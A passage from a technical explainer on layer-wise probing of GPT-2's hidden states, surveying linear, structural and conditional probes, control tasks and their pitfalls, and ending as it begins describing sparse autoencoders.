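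Restricting the decoder limits what it can add. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) passes the state through a bottleneck of 1% of its width to reduce the number of parameters. In a model as wide as GPT-2 XL, the bottleneck would be 16 numbers, and the map would have 51,200 parameters instead of 2.56 million. But a narrow map may also miss information that is easy to read from the full state, so poor results would not show that the information is absent.

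Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that transformers must keep some information in linear form because parts of the model read it linearly. An attention head, once its attention weights are fixed, applies a matrix to the states it reads, and so does the unembedding after normalisation. Any feature that these parts can read in all contexts must therefore occupy directions that don't change with context. This follows almost directly from assuming that the feature is linearly readable, so it doesn't establish which features GPT-2 represents this way or at what depth.

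Their experiment shows why the assumption matters. They trained a two-layer transformer to do modular division, but replaced its linear output step with an MLP. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on new examples, while in some runs a linear decoder trained on the same states reached only about 20%. The states held the information the MLP needed, but not in a form the linear decoder could use.

GPT-2's output step is linear apart from normalisation, so its final prediction must be readable with the lens. The nonlinear MLPs that take intermediate states as input don't require those states to be readable in the same way.

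## What linear probes decode at each layer

The SIPIT search recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 small's last-layer states. Linear probes did much worse in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), where they identified each word's base form correctly 84% of the time at the start of GPT-2 small and 53% at the end. SIPIT reruns GPT-2 for every guess, whereas a probe only multiplies the state by a matrix, so the probe's accuracy measures how easy the information is to read at each depth.

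### How a layer-wise probing experiment works

Suppose we want to know whether GPT-2 small's states show that "walked" is in the past tense. The experiment goes like this:

1. Collect sentences in which people have labelled the tense of the verbs.
2. Choose which token's state to use, such as the verb's own.
3. Run the sentences through GPT-2 with its weights fixed and store the state at that position at every depth. In GPT-2 small there are 13 such states, the embedding state and one after each block.
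4. Divide the examples into a training set and a test set.
5. Train a separate probe for each depth on the training set.
6. Measure each probe's accuracy on the test set and plot it against depth.

Li and Subramani used ridge regression, for which there is an exact solution. If the rows of $X$ are the training states, and $Y$ has a 1 in each row for the correct label and 0 elsewhere, the probe's matrix is

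$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where $\lambda$ is a small number that discourages large weights.

A probe's results depend heavily on which token position it reads. At the verb, the embedding already identifies the token, so even before the first block runs, a probe can decode anything that follows from the word's form. At the last token of the sentence, usually a full stop, a probe depends on what attention has brought in from the other words.

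Some researchers instead average the states over all positions. The average of the embedding states depends on which tokens the text contains and, through the position embeddings, on the text's length, but not on the order of the tokens. So a probe on averaged states can use the text's vocabulary even before the first layer.

### The current word

The most direct test would be to train probes to identify the current token at every layer. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) did this for Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, and also trained probes for each of the three previous tokens and the next one. It suggests that when these tokens become hard to decode at the end of a name, the model may be treating the whole name as one vocabulary item.

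Li and Subramani seem to have made the closest measurement for GPT-2. They probed for the lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share, and for inflection, such as plural or past tense. They ran complete sentences from GUM, an annotated English corpus, through the model and probed the state at the last token of each word. The table gives the accuracy of the linear probes in per cent.

| Model | Property | Start | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | End |
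|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Lexeme | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-2 large | Lexeme | 87.4 | 81.8 | 71.1 | 66.5 | 57.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | Lexeme | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| GPT-2 small | Inflection | 93.9 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 90.9 |
| GPT-2 large | Inflection | 92.7 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | Inflection | 92.9 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 94.6 | 91.5 |

The first column probably describes the embedding state, which Hugging Face's software returns first. The last probably describes the state after the final normalisation.

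In all three model sizes, the probe decodes the lexeme most accurately at the start, and its accuracy falls at each later depth in the table. Even the starting score is below 100%, partly because the last token of a split word doesn't always identify the word. For example, "iens" could end several words besides "sapiens". Rare lexemes also account for most of the errors, since the probe has few examples of them to learn from. The larger models score higher, but we can't conclude that they preserve words better, because their wider states also give the probe more numbers to work with.

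Some of the information that the linear probe can no longer decode is still present in a nonlinear form. Li and Subramani also trained a small MLP probe, which identified the lexeme 82% of the time halfway through GPT-2 small, compared with 67% for the linear probe. Their control test suggests that part of this advantage comes from the MLP memorising words.

At the last layer of GPT-2 small, the MLP probe's accuracy fell to 7.5%, while the linear probe scored 53% on the same states. The information was there, but the MLP probe failed to decode it. Its small size of 64 hidden units can't fully explain the failure, because a probe of the same size reached 70.5% at three quarters of the depth. Its training may have failed on the last layer's unusual states. A low score doesn't by itself show that information is missing, even when the probe is nonlinear.

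The fall in lexeme accuracy also seems to be learned. Using public checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B, Li and Subramani found that the lexeme became harder to read as training continued. This fits with models learning to replace information about the current word with information that helps predict the next one.

### Inflection and part of speech

Probe scores for inflection change little with depth. In GPT-2 small, they are 94% at the start, 97% halfway through and 91% at the end. A high score at the start is expected, because a word's form usually shows its inflection. Words like "cut" look the same in the past and present, so telling the tenses apart requires context, which may explain the small rise in the middle.

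Li and Subramani found that in GPT-2's middle layers, one or two directions could account for at least half of the variance. The outlier dimensions that cause this also distort cosine similarity, but a trained probe can give them small weights and use the rest of the hidden state. Its accuracy can therefore stay high in layers where cosine similarity is not very informative.

For part of speech, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested GPT-2 small on OntoNotes, a corpus with several kinds of linguistic labels. They trained a linear classifier on the last layer's states and an MLP on a learned weighted average of the states after all 12 blocks. Besides part of speech, they tested four other properties:

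- the type of a phrase, such as a verb phrase
- the type of a named entity, such as an organisation
- semantic role, such as who did something or whom it affected
- coreference, meaning whether two expressions refer to the same thing

All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Property | Always guessing the commonest label | Linear, last layer | MLP, mixed layers | Linear, last layer of an untrained GPT-2 |
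|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 12.6 | 89.6 | 94.0 | 38.8 |
| Phrase type | 35.7 | 71.3 | 82.1 | 42.7 |
| Named entity | 15.9 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 29.8 |
| Semantic role | 33.4 | 77.4 | 84.1 | 48.0 |
| Coreference | 78.3 | 81.2 | 87.1 | 78.3 |

These scores should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. A linear probe gets 81% on coreference, compared with 71% for one on phrase type, but always guessing the most common answer would get 78% on coreference, so the coreference probe improves on that by only 3 points.

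It's also hard to say why the MLP does better, because it is nonlinear and has access to earlier layers, where a property may be easier to decode. Li and colleagues left the embedding state out of the mixture and didn't report the linear probe's accuracy at each layer. We therefore know how well the linear probe decodes these properties at the end of GPT-2 small, but not where its accuracy peaks or how much of that accuracy is already available from the embeddings.

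Much of a probe's accuracy on part of speech probably comes from word identity, since a probe can learn that "table" is usually a noun and "the" is always a determiner without using context. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) prevented this in a test of DeBERTa, a model related to BERT, by using different words for training and testing. Accuracy was still around 90%, and the information was consistently present from about layer 3 onwards. This result is for a different model, but the same split would make a GPT-2 experiment much more informative.

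### Syntax

A sentence's structure can't be read from one word, so researchers have tested it in two other ways. One uses the distances between words in a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, looks for a matrix $B$ such that

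$$\lVert B(x_i - x_j) \rVert^2 \approx \text{tree distance between words } i \text{ and } j$$

Researchers then link the words so that the total predicted distance is as small as possible, and compare the resulting tree with the correct one.

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, applied this probe to GPT-2 at every layer, starting from the embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, the correlation between predicted and true distances reached 0.85, the same as for BERT-base. They plotted the scores for each layer but did not list the numbers. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) repeated the measurement on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of parsed English, and closely matched their results for GPT-2 small and XL. In most of the models it tested, the probe did best at a layer in the first half. Across models, it found no broad relationship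 between the probe's accuracy in recovering trees and the model's performance on grammar tests.

GPT-2 does this well even though it can't revise the states of earlier words. Someone who reads "Even though the band left the party" is likely to take "the party" as what the band left. If the next word is "went", "the party" must instead be the subject of a new clause. BERT could then change its states for "left" and "party", but GPT-2 can only compute the state for "went". Eisape and colleagues found that the probe places "party" closer to "went" than to "left", which removes the earlier link between "left" and "party" from the predicted tree.

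The other approach tests whether a state distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to GPT-2 XL using BLiMP, a dataset of 67 tasks with 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and the ungrammatical "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". For every task and layer, the paper trains a linear classifier on the state at the sentence's last token and measures its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false positives and false negatives.

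The last token in these sentences is normally a full stop or question mark, so a probe on the embedding state should do little better than guessing. The scores rose through about the first third of GPT-2 XL's 48 blocks, then declined slightly. He and colleagues also recorded how many layers each kind of task needed to come within 1% of its best score:

| Kind of task | Example of the error | Layers needed, on average |
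|---|---|---|
| Syntax | a verb with the wrong kind of object | about 14 |
| Morphology | "casseroles disgusts" | about 16 |
| Where syntax meets meaning | "himself" referring to the wrong person | about 20 |

Tasks with more complex sentences needed more layers, with a correlation of 0.58. (The measure of complexity was the depth of the syntax tree divided by the length of the sentence.)

In some of these tasks, a probe can succeed using vocabulary alone. To distinguish "Aaron broke the unicycle" from "Aaron broken the unicycle", it only has to detect "broken". He et al. therefore excluded 26 tasks in which averaged GloVe vectors, which ignore word order and context, scored above 0.9. In the other 41 tasks, vocabulary could still give a score of up to 0.9. Some of the rise may therefore occur because attention copies information about the sentence's words to the full stop, rather than because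 GPT-2 computes whether the sentence is grammatical.

### Sentiment and task type

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) tested how early sentiment can be decoded, without training a probe on labels. It split the states of positive and negative adjectives into two clusters, then checked whether other words fell into the correct one. In GPT-2 XL, adjectives separated perfectly from the earliest layers, but accuracy on adverbs stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing for many layers. A direction that captures sentiment for one class of words in the early layers may therefore fail for another.

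*Understanding Transformers for Bot Detection in Twitter* (2021) trained linear classifiers to predict properties of whole texts, such as sentiment, from the state of GPT-2's end token at each layer, and compared them with classifiers on BERT. GPT-2 did slightly better than BERT at most layers on sentiment and on detecting tweets written by bots. On judging grammaticality and recognising paraphrases, it matched or beat BERT only in the early layers. The researchers had first fine-tuned both models on these tasks, so the results don't describe the states of the released GPT-2.

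Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, tested whether a probe could identify the kind of task in a prompt. They wrote synthetic prompts for sentiment analysis, addition and factual questions, averaged the states over all tokens in each prompt, and trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to identify the task from these averages. Mean accuracy at the last layer over 10 splits of the data was 67% for DistilGPT-2 (a compressed version of GPT-2 with six blocks), 60% for GPT-2 small and 73% for GPT-2 medium. Guessing among three equally common tasks would get 33%.

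In Raja and Vats's layer-by-layer experiment, accuracy rose steadily with depth in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, it rose steeply in the second half of the layers and approached 90% in the final ones. They conclude that later layers contain more task-relevant information.

Vocabulary and templates alone could produce accuracy this high. An addition problem contains numbers and a plus sign, while a review contains words like "movie" and "beautifully". These differences are already in the average of the embedding states, so a linear probe might separate the three tasks before block 0. Raja and Vats don't report accuracy for a probe on the embedding state or for a classifier that only counts words. Without at least one of these baselines, we can't tell whether the probe uses task information computed by GPT-2's layers or only differences in wording.

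Averaging the states across positions might explain why accuracy rises, which vocabulary alone does not. In much of GPT-2 medium, the state at the first position has about ten times the norm of the others, so in a ten-token prompt it can outweigh the other nine combined. The average then mostly reflects the first token and, because the sum is divided by the number of tokens, the length of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the first state falls again near the end of the network. If the same happens in GPT-2 medium, the other tokens would count for more in the average, and accuracy could rise without any layer computing anything new about the task. Leaving out the first position would test this.

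The figures are also inconsistent. One experiment gives 73% for GPT-2 medium's last layer, and the other gives nearly 90% for its final layers, apparently with the same method. GPT-2 small scores below the smaller DistilGPT-2, even though the paper describes a consistent improvement with size. The set of prompts may have been small enough for chance to affect the results.

### How to interpret a curve

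When probe accuracy rises across layers, attention may have brought information from other positions to the one being probed, or a block may have made information easier for a linear probe to decode. The rise doesn't mean that the blocks have added information about the input, because the embeddings at all positions together already contain all of it.

The second possibility needs no context. For the four tokens from the first section, at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), a linear probe that predicts whether a token's coordinates have the same sign can get at most three right. If an MLP adds a third coordinate equal to the product of the first two, the probe can get all four right. Its accuracy rises from 75% to 100%, although the stream contains no new information.

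A probe's score may also rise across layers because the probe is decoding a different property from the one being tested. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama 3 to find pairs of parallel phrases in Latin sermons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the score rose from about 0.73 in the earliest layers to more than 0.90 in later ones. The probes may have been picking up the distance between phrases rather than the rhetorical device, since parallel phrases tend to be close together and a method that used only distance scored 0.98.

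Probe accuracy can stay flat across layers even when the starting vector doesn't pass through unchanged. In the two-token toy model, accuracy would stay at 100% even though block 1 cancels that vector. The usual method can't detect this change because it trains a new probe at each depth. If a single probe trained on an early state also works on later states without retraining, the information is still in the same directions, although later blocks may have rewritten it there.

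Flat curves can also result from a test that is too easy or too hard. The probe score for inflection starts at 94% in GPT-2 small, so it has little room to rise. McGovern and colleagues also tested whether their probes could find stories with the same underlying plot, and the score stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 at every layer. That seems more like a failure to detect the plot than evidence that the model carries it through unchanged.

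**A falling curve** could mean that GPT-2 has deleted information, made it nonlinear or buried it under other content. To see how burying works, suppose one coordinate starts at 1 for one word and −1 for another, and no later block removes this difference. But suppose that later blocks also add something to the coordinate that depends on context, with a normal distribution around zero. The best a probe can do with this coordinate is:

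| Standard deviation of what later blocks add | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 69% |

Here accuracy falls even though pass-through is complete. This could be part of what happens to the lexeme in GPT-2. The large number of possible lexemes makes the fall worse, because the probe can confuse one with another when the state is only slightly unclear. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the number of possible answers may explain part of the difference between lexeme and inflection.

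### Where the GPT-2 studies disagree

Li and Subramani decoded inflection with 93% accuracy at the start of GPT-2 XL, but He and colleagues found that morphology took about 16 layers to become decodable, longer than syntax. Most of this difference comes from where they probed. Li and Subramani probed the inflected word to identify its form, while He and colleagues probed the end of the sentence to determine whether the form was correct. To detect that "disgusts" is wrong after "casseroles", GPT-2 has to compare the two words and carry the result to the full stop, where the probe reads it. A probe at "disgusts" might find the error several layers earlier.

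At each token, GPT-2 can use only that token and earlier ones, while BERT can also use later ones. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) probed BERT for four types of sentence construction at the subject, verb, object and determiner. Probe accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing at layer 1, and above 90% for all the probes from layer 2 onwards. Probes on GPT-2 couldn't reach this accuracy at the subject if the construction depends on words that come later.

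The order in which properties appear is harder to settle. According to a popular account based on BERT, models process part of speech first, then phrases, then meaning. Li and colleagues looked for this order in GPT-2 small and got three different answers:

- With the MLP on mixed layers, the order was part of speech, phrase type, semantic role, named entity and coreference, as in BERT.
- With the linear probe, named entities still came after part of speech, but the other three properties came before it.
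- With a method that adds learned vectors to the prompt and has GPT-2 itself give the label, semantic role came first and part of speech last.

They summarised each result by its average layer,

$$\bar\ell = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} n(\ell)\,\ell$$

where $n(\ell)$ is the share that layer $\ell$ contributes. But this share has different meanings. For the MLP, it is the weight that the probe gives to each layer's state. For the other two methods, it is the share of important attention heads in each layer, after the researchers removed the 48 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads that the task needed least.

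The three methods' results could differ even if each method worked perfectly. For example, a head in block 2 could write a word's semantic role into the stream, where it remains readable until block 10. Counting heads would place the role at block 2, while a probe that weights states could place it anywhere from block 2 to block 10. An order found with one method therefore may not hold for another, but the disagreement doesn't show that GPT-2 lacks an order.

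## Probes that separate new information from carried-over information

A linear probe on GPT-2 small's last-layer states identifies a word's part of speech 89.6% of the time. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) trained a similar probe on the same corpus with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and it reached 90.8% using the word embeddings before any block had run. The models and training procedures differ, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but a score of about 90% doesn't require context.

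A probe may therefore score highly at a late layer only by identifying the word and applying the usual tag it has learned for that word. This can happen whether the word's identity was carried forward from the embedding or re-encoded by the blocks.

### Untrained networks

One check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. When Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2 small's weights, their linear probe's accuracy fell to 38.8%. That is still three times the accuracy of always guessing the most common tag, because random embeddings also differ from word to word, so a probe can learn the tags of some words.

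Training therefore makes part of speech much easier to read from GPT-2. But the reset randomised both the embeddings and the blocks, so we can't tell which made the difference. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, avoided this problem in ELMo, an older model with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings. They kept the trained embeddings and ran an untrained recurrent network over them. A linear probe on that network's output scored 96.3%, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, so nearly all of the accuracy was available without any trained layer above the embeddings.

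### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang also designed a control task that measures how well a probe can memorise words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "table" might always count as a verb, whatever the sentence. The only way to predict these tags is to recognise each word and look up its label. They then trained the same kind of probe on the random tags and computed

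$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

The table shows the results for linear probes on ELMo, in per cent.

| State | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network over trained embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes predict the real part-of-speech tags slightly more accurately at the first layer than at the second. Individual words are also easier to identify at the first layer, which could explain the difference, so the second layer may represent part of speech just as well.

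The kind of probe matters even more. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe scored 97.3% on real part-of-speech tags and 92.8% on random ones, so its high score on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents part of speech. Shrinking the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, from 4.5 to 16.6 points while barely lowering its accuracy on real tags.

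Accuracy on random tags depends on the model's states as well as on the probe, though Hewitt and Liang treat it as a measure of the probe. In GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues' linear probe scored 48.8% on random tags, and 35.8% after they reset the model's weights. Their prompting method dropped from 74.5% to 7.7%. Training evidently makes words easier to identify from the states. This complicates comparing probes by selectivity, but it makes the random-tag score useful here, because the score indicates how easily a probe can recognise the current word at each layer.

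Li and Subramani ran control tasks at every layer of the models they tested. Selectivity was about 40 to 60 points for inflection but close to zero for the lexeme. The results they discuss average GPT-2 with other small models. They conclude that the probes' early success on the lexeme mostly reflects surface correlations. However, a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so a probe can solve both the real task and the control task by recognising the word. We should therefore expect selectivity near zero even if the states identified every word perfectly.

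High selectivity for inflection shows that the probe does more than look up words, but it doesn't show that the blocks computed anything. Suppose the embeddings of past-tense verbs share a direction. A probe could learn that direction from some verbs and apply it to others. If the direction passed through all 12 blocks unchanged, selectivity would be high at every depth.

The same problem affects the method in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels using a probe. The count is higher for labels that are harder to learn, and the probe doesn't need to be tuned on control tasks. But a simple direction inherited from the embeddings would also be easy to learn.

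### Holding the word fixed

To check that a probe isn't only reading information carried over from the embedding, we can compare occurrences of the same word. For example, "cut" can be past or present tense. If two occurrences of "cut" are at the same position in their texts, their embedding states in GPT-2 are identical, so any difference between their later states must have come from earlier words through attention. If a probe on those later states predicts the tense better than always guessing the more common one, it is using information the blocks added.

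We can apply this to many words at once by shuffling the real tags among the occurrences of each word. If "cut" is past tense in 60 of 100 sentences, it still has 60 past-tense labels after shuffling, but they are assigned to its sentences at random. A probe trained on the shuffled tags can learn how often each word takes each tag, but nothing systematic about context. The gap between its score and that of a probe trained on the real tags measures what context contributes.

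*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels in the same way, but among states at the same position rather than the same word. Its probes predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone. The shuffling preserves the link between position and success but removes other information about which states succeed. The real probes still outperform the shuffled ones in all 50 cases at the paper's main layers, by an average of 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

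For part of speech, the method only works on words that can take more than one tag. It also doesn't show that GPT-2 has computed the tag, because if attention copies "yesterday" to the position of "cut", the probe itself can use that to classify "cut" as past tense.

### Subtracting the embedding's score

An embedding baseline covers all words, ambiguous or not. We train one probe on the later state, written $\phi(X)$ for an input text $X$, and another on the embedding $B$, and subtract their scores:

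$$\mathrm{Perf}(\phi(X)) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

In Li and Subramani's figures for inflection in GPT-2 small, this difference is about +3 percentage points halfway through the model and −3 at the end. Despite the negative figure, the last state may still contain new information about inflection, since it may have lost some of the information in the embedding and gained some that the embedding lacked.

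Suppose a text has 100 words, and the embedding encodes each word's usual tag, which is correct for 90 of them. A later state marks the ten exceptions and encodes their correct tags, but contains nothing about usual tags. A probe on this state tags those ten words correctly. For the other 90, it can only predict the most common tag, which is correct for 30 of them.

| What the probe receives | Tags correct |
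|---|---|
| Embedding only | 90 |
| Later state only | 40 |
| Both | 100 |

The baseline difference is 40 − 90 = −50 points, even though the state supplies exactly what the embedding is missing. Adding the state to a probe that already has the embedding improves it by 100 − 90 = 10 points.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues call this second comparison conditional probing:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

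The square brackets mean the two vectors are joined end to end. In the second term, a vector of zeros replaces the later state. Both probes receive the embedding, so the comparison doesn't penalize the later state if it no longer contains information that is already in the embedding.

They measure the gain as usable information, which depends on a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$. In their experiments, this family contains all linear probes. The uncertainty about a label $Y$ that remains after the best probe in the family has seen $R$ is

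$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right]$$

where $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits. Conditional usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty when the probe receives the later state as well as the embedding:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$$

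In theory this can't be negative, because the probe can always give the later state zero weight.

Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase through computation alone. In the earlier four-token example, an MLP's extra coordinate raises a linear probe's accuracy from 75% to 100%, a conditional gain of 25 points, without adding any information from context. A positive gain is therefore evidence of transformation, but the blocks may only have made the embedding easier for the probe to read.

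### What conditional probing found

In ELMo, the baseline difference for part of speech was 0.20 bits at the first layer and 0.16 at the second. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so the gap between the layers halved from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Much of the first layer's apparent advantage was information already in the embeddings, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected.

The change was clearer in RoBERTa. Subtracting the uncertainties that Hewitt and colleagues report for each layer gives these figures, in bits:

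| State | Baseline difference | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|
| After block 0 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| After block 3 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| After block 7 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| After block 11 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

Between blocks 3 and 11, the baseline difference falls by a fifth and the conditional gain by only 3%. Most of the decline is therefore in information that was already available in the embedding. Part-of-speech information that was absent from the embedding lasts almost to the end, deeper than ordinary probing suggested. Conditioning somewhat reduces the decline for grammatical relations between words, but barely changes the trends for named entities or sentiment.

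These results come from RoBERTa, and there seems to be no published replication on GPT-2. RoBERTa reads text in both directions and learns to fill in hidden words. GPT-2 has to turn each state into a prediction of the next word, so information about the current word's part of speech could fade sooner.

In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) repeated the experiment on seven BERT models, each for a different language. They separated words with their usual tag from words with an unusual one. For usual tags, the gain peaked after an average of 3.6 of the 12 layers with the ordinary baseline and 7.3 with conditioning. For unusual tags, the peak moved from 6.1 to 7.6.

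The deeper peak therefore recurs, but not for the reason the 100-word example suggests. In five of the seven models, the conditional gain on unusual tags fell faster in the late layers than the gain on usual tags did, whereas it should have lasted longest if late layers mainly supplied the exceptions. One possible reason is that the probes trained on only 1,000 sentences, so the later states could have helped them with words they had rarely seen, even when the tag was the usual one.

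Kunz and Kuhlmann also replaced the embedding baseline with the previous layer, which measures what each layer adds:

$$\mathrm{Acc}([x_k; x_{k-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(x_{k-1})$$

On average, the first three layers contributed about 76% of the total gain for both usual and unusual tags. So a property can be easiest to read at a layer well after the ones that added most of the information.

### Artefacts in claims about layers

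The popular account of BERT as a pipeline from part of speech to meaning comes largely from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined this claim and a similar one from another 2019 paper in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), and found the evidence inconclusive.

In the other paper, accuracy on verb tense differed by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11, so it makes little sense to call tense a property of the upper layers.

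Averaging layer numbers can also create an apparent order among tasks. Suppose that in a 24-layer model, 60% of the gain on one task comes at layer 1 and the rest is spread evenly over all the layers. The average layer is 5.6. If only 20% comes at layer 1 on another task, the average is 10.2, although the largest gain is at layer 1 for both tasks. Something similar seems to have happened in BERT. The largest gain came within the first four layers on all eight of Tenney and colleagues' tasks, and at the first layer on six of them. Li and colleagues' orderings for GPT-2 also use average layers, so they may have the same problem.

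Results can vary with the sentence and with the probe's random starting weights. Niu and colleagues trained a probe that adjusts how much it relies on each layer and token for each sentence. In a test for swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation of its preferred layer was 2.2 layers with one set of starting weights and 0.8 with another. The choice of token was much more stable. For tense, for example, the probe relied on the verb at nearly every layer.

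Reporting only the layer where a probe is most accurate can also hide how widely information is spread across layers. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found part-of-speech information in more layers than the peak in accuracy suggested. *Where meaning lives* (2026) raises the concern that a property's apparent location may depend on how researchers extract a word's vector from the model.

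Comparisons between datasets need another correction. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then probed them for a quantity needed in the calculation. On a different kind of data, the probe's $R^2$, the share of variance it explained, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The states seemed to have got worse. But the best score possible from the full input had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the score available from simple inputs had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. As a share of the range between these two limits, the probe's score went from

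$$\frac{0.64 - 0.01}{0.82 - 0.01} \approx 78\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{0.40 - 0.09}{0.47 - 0.09} \approx 82\%$$

The conditional gain also roughly halved, so conditional probing didn't avoid the problem. Within one dataset, the limits are the same at every layer, so correcting for them wouldn't change the shape of a GPT-2 curve, but it would matter when comparing GPT-2's curves on news articles and tweets.

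### An experiment for GPT-2

An experiment on GPT-2 small could combine these controls:

1. Collect many sentences with tagged words, including plenty of words that can take more than one tag. Keep only words that GPT-2 represents as a single token. If a word is split, its last token doesn't contain the earlier pieces, and copying them would look like new information.
2. Store the embedding state and the state after each block. Standardise every coordinate, so that the greater length of late states and their outlier dimensions don't distort the comparison.
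3. At each depth, train linear probes on the embedding state, on the later state and on both together. Compute the conditional gain in bits on new sentences, and repeat with different samples to see how much it varies.
4. Repeat step 3 with the tags shuffled within each word. Any gain that remains comes from making the word or its usual tag easier to read. The additional gain with real tags comes from context.
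5. Repeat step 3 with GPT-2's embeddings intact but its blocks randomised. Even random attention mixes in neighbouring words, so this shows how much of the gain requires trained blocks.

These steps separate new information from information that the embedding already makes readable. They don't separate pass-through from re-encoding, because a perfect copy of the word in new directions would add nothing to a probe that already has the embedding. For that, we can use the fact that a linear probe's score splits in the same way as the stream:

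$$w \cdot x_k = w \cdot x_{\text{emb}} + \sum_{j=0}^{k} w \cdot (a_j + m_j)$$

Here $w$ contains the weights of the probe trained on the later state alone, adjusted for the standardisation. The first term is the score from what the skip connection carried forward, and the sum is the score from what the blocks wrote. In the two-token toy model, token A is at (3, 4) after block 0. A probe with weights (3, 4) gives it a score of 25, of which 9 comes from the embedding and 16 from the block. After block 1, the token is at (0, 4). A new probe with weights (0, 4) gives it a score of 16, all from the blocks.

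The conditional gain should be small if GPT-2 mostly passes part of speech through or mostly re-encodes what the embedding showed. With pass-through, the embedding should supply most of the probe's score; with re-encoding, the blocks should. A large gain that depends on the real tags would indicate information from context. The split between embedding and blocks isn't unique, however, because when both identify a word, two equally accurate probes can rely on them in different proportions.

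Even a clear result would not show that GPT-2 uses the information, because none of these probes is part of the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) shows that the information a probe can read from BERT can differ greatly from what BERT uses. Ordinary probes could read broad part-of-speech categories with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing this information from one layer at a time hurt BERT's word predictions most at layer 11. To find out which of GPT-2's later blocks use a word's part of speech, we would have to change that information inside the model and measure the effect on the output, as activation patching does.

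## Tracking learned features from layer to layer

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, unlike a linear probe, which can only test for a property that a researcher has chosen and labelled. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's states and represents each state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call these directions features, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic. With a dictionary for each layer of GPT-2, researchers can study which features continue from one layer to the next.

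### How the dictionary works

Given a state $x$, the autoencoder computes an activation $f_i$ for every feature and rebuilds the state from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positively active. Training minimises

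$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which keeps most features at zero for any one token.

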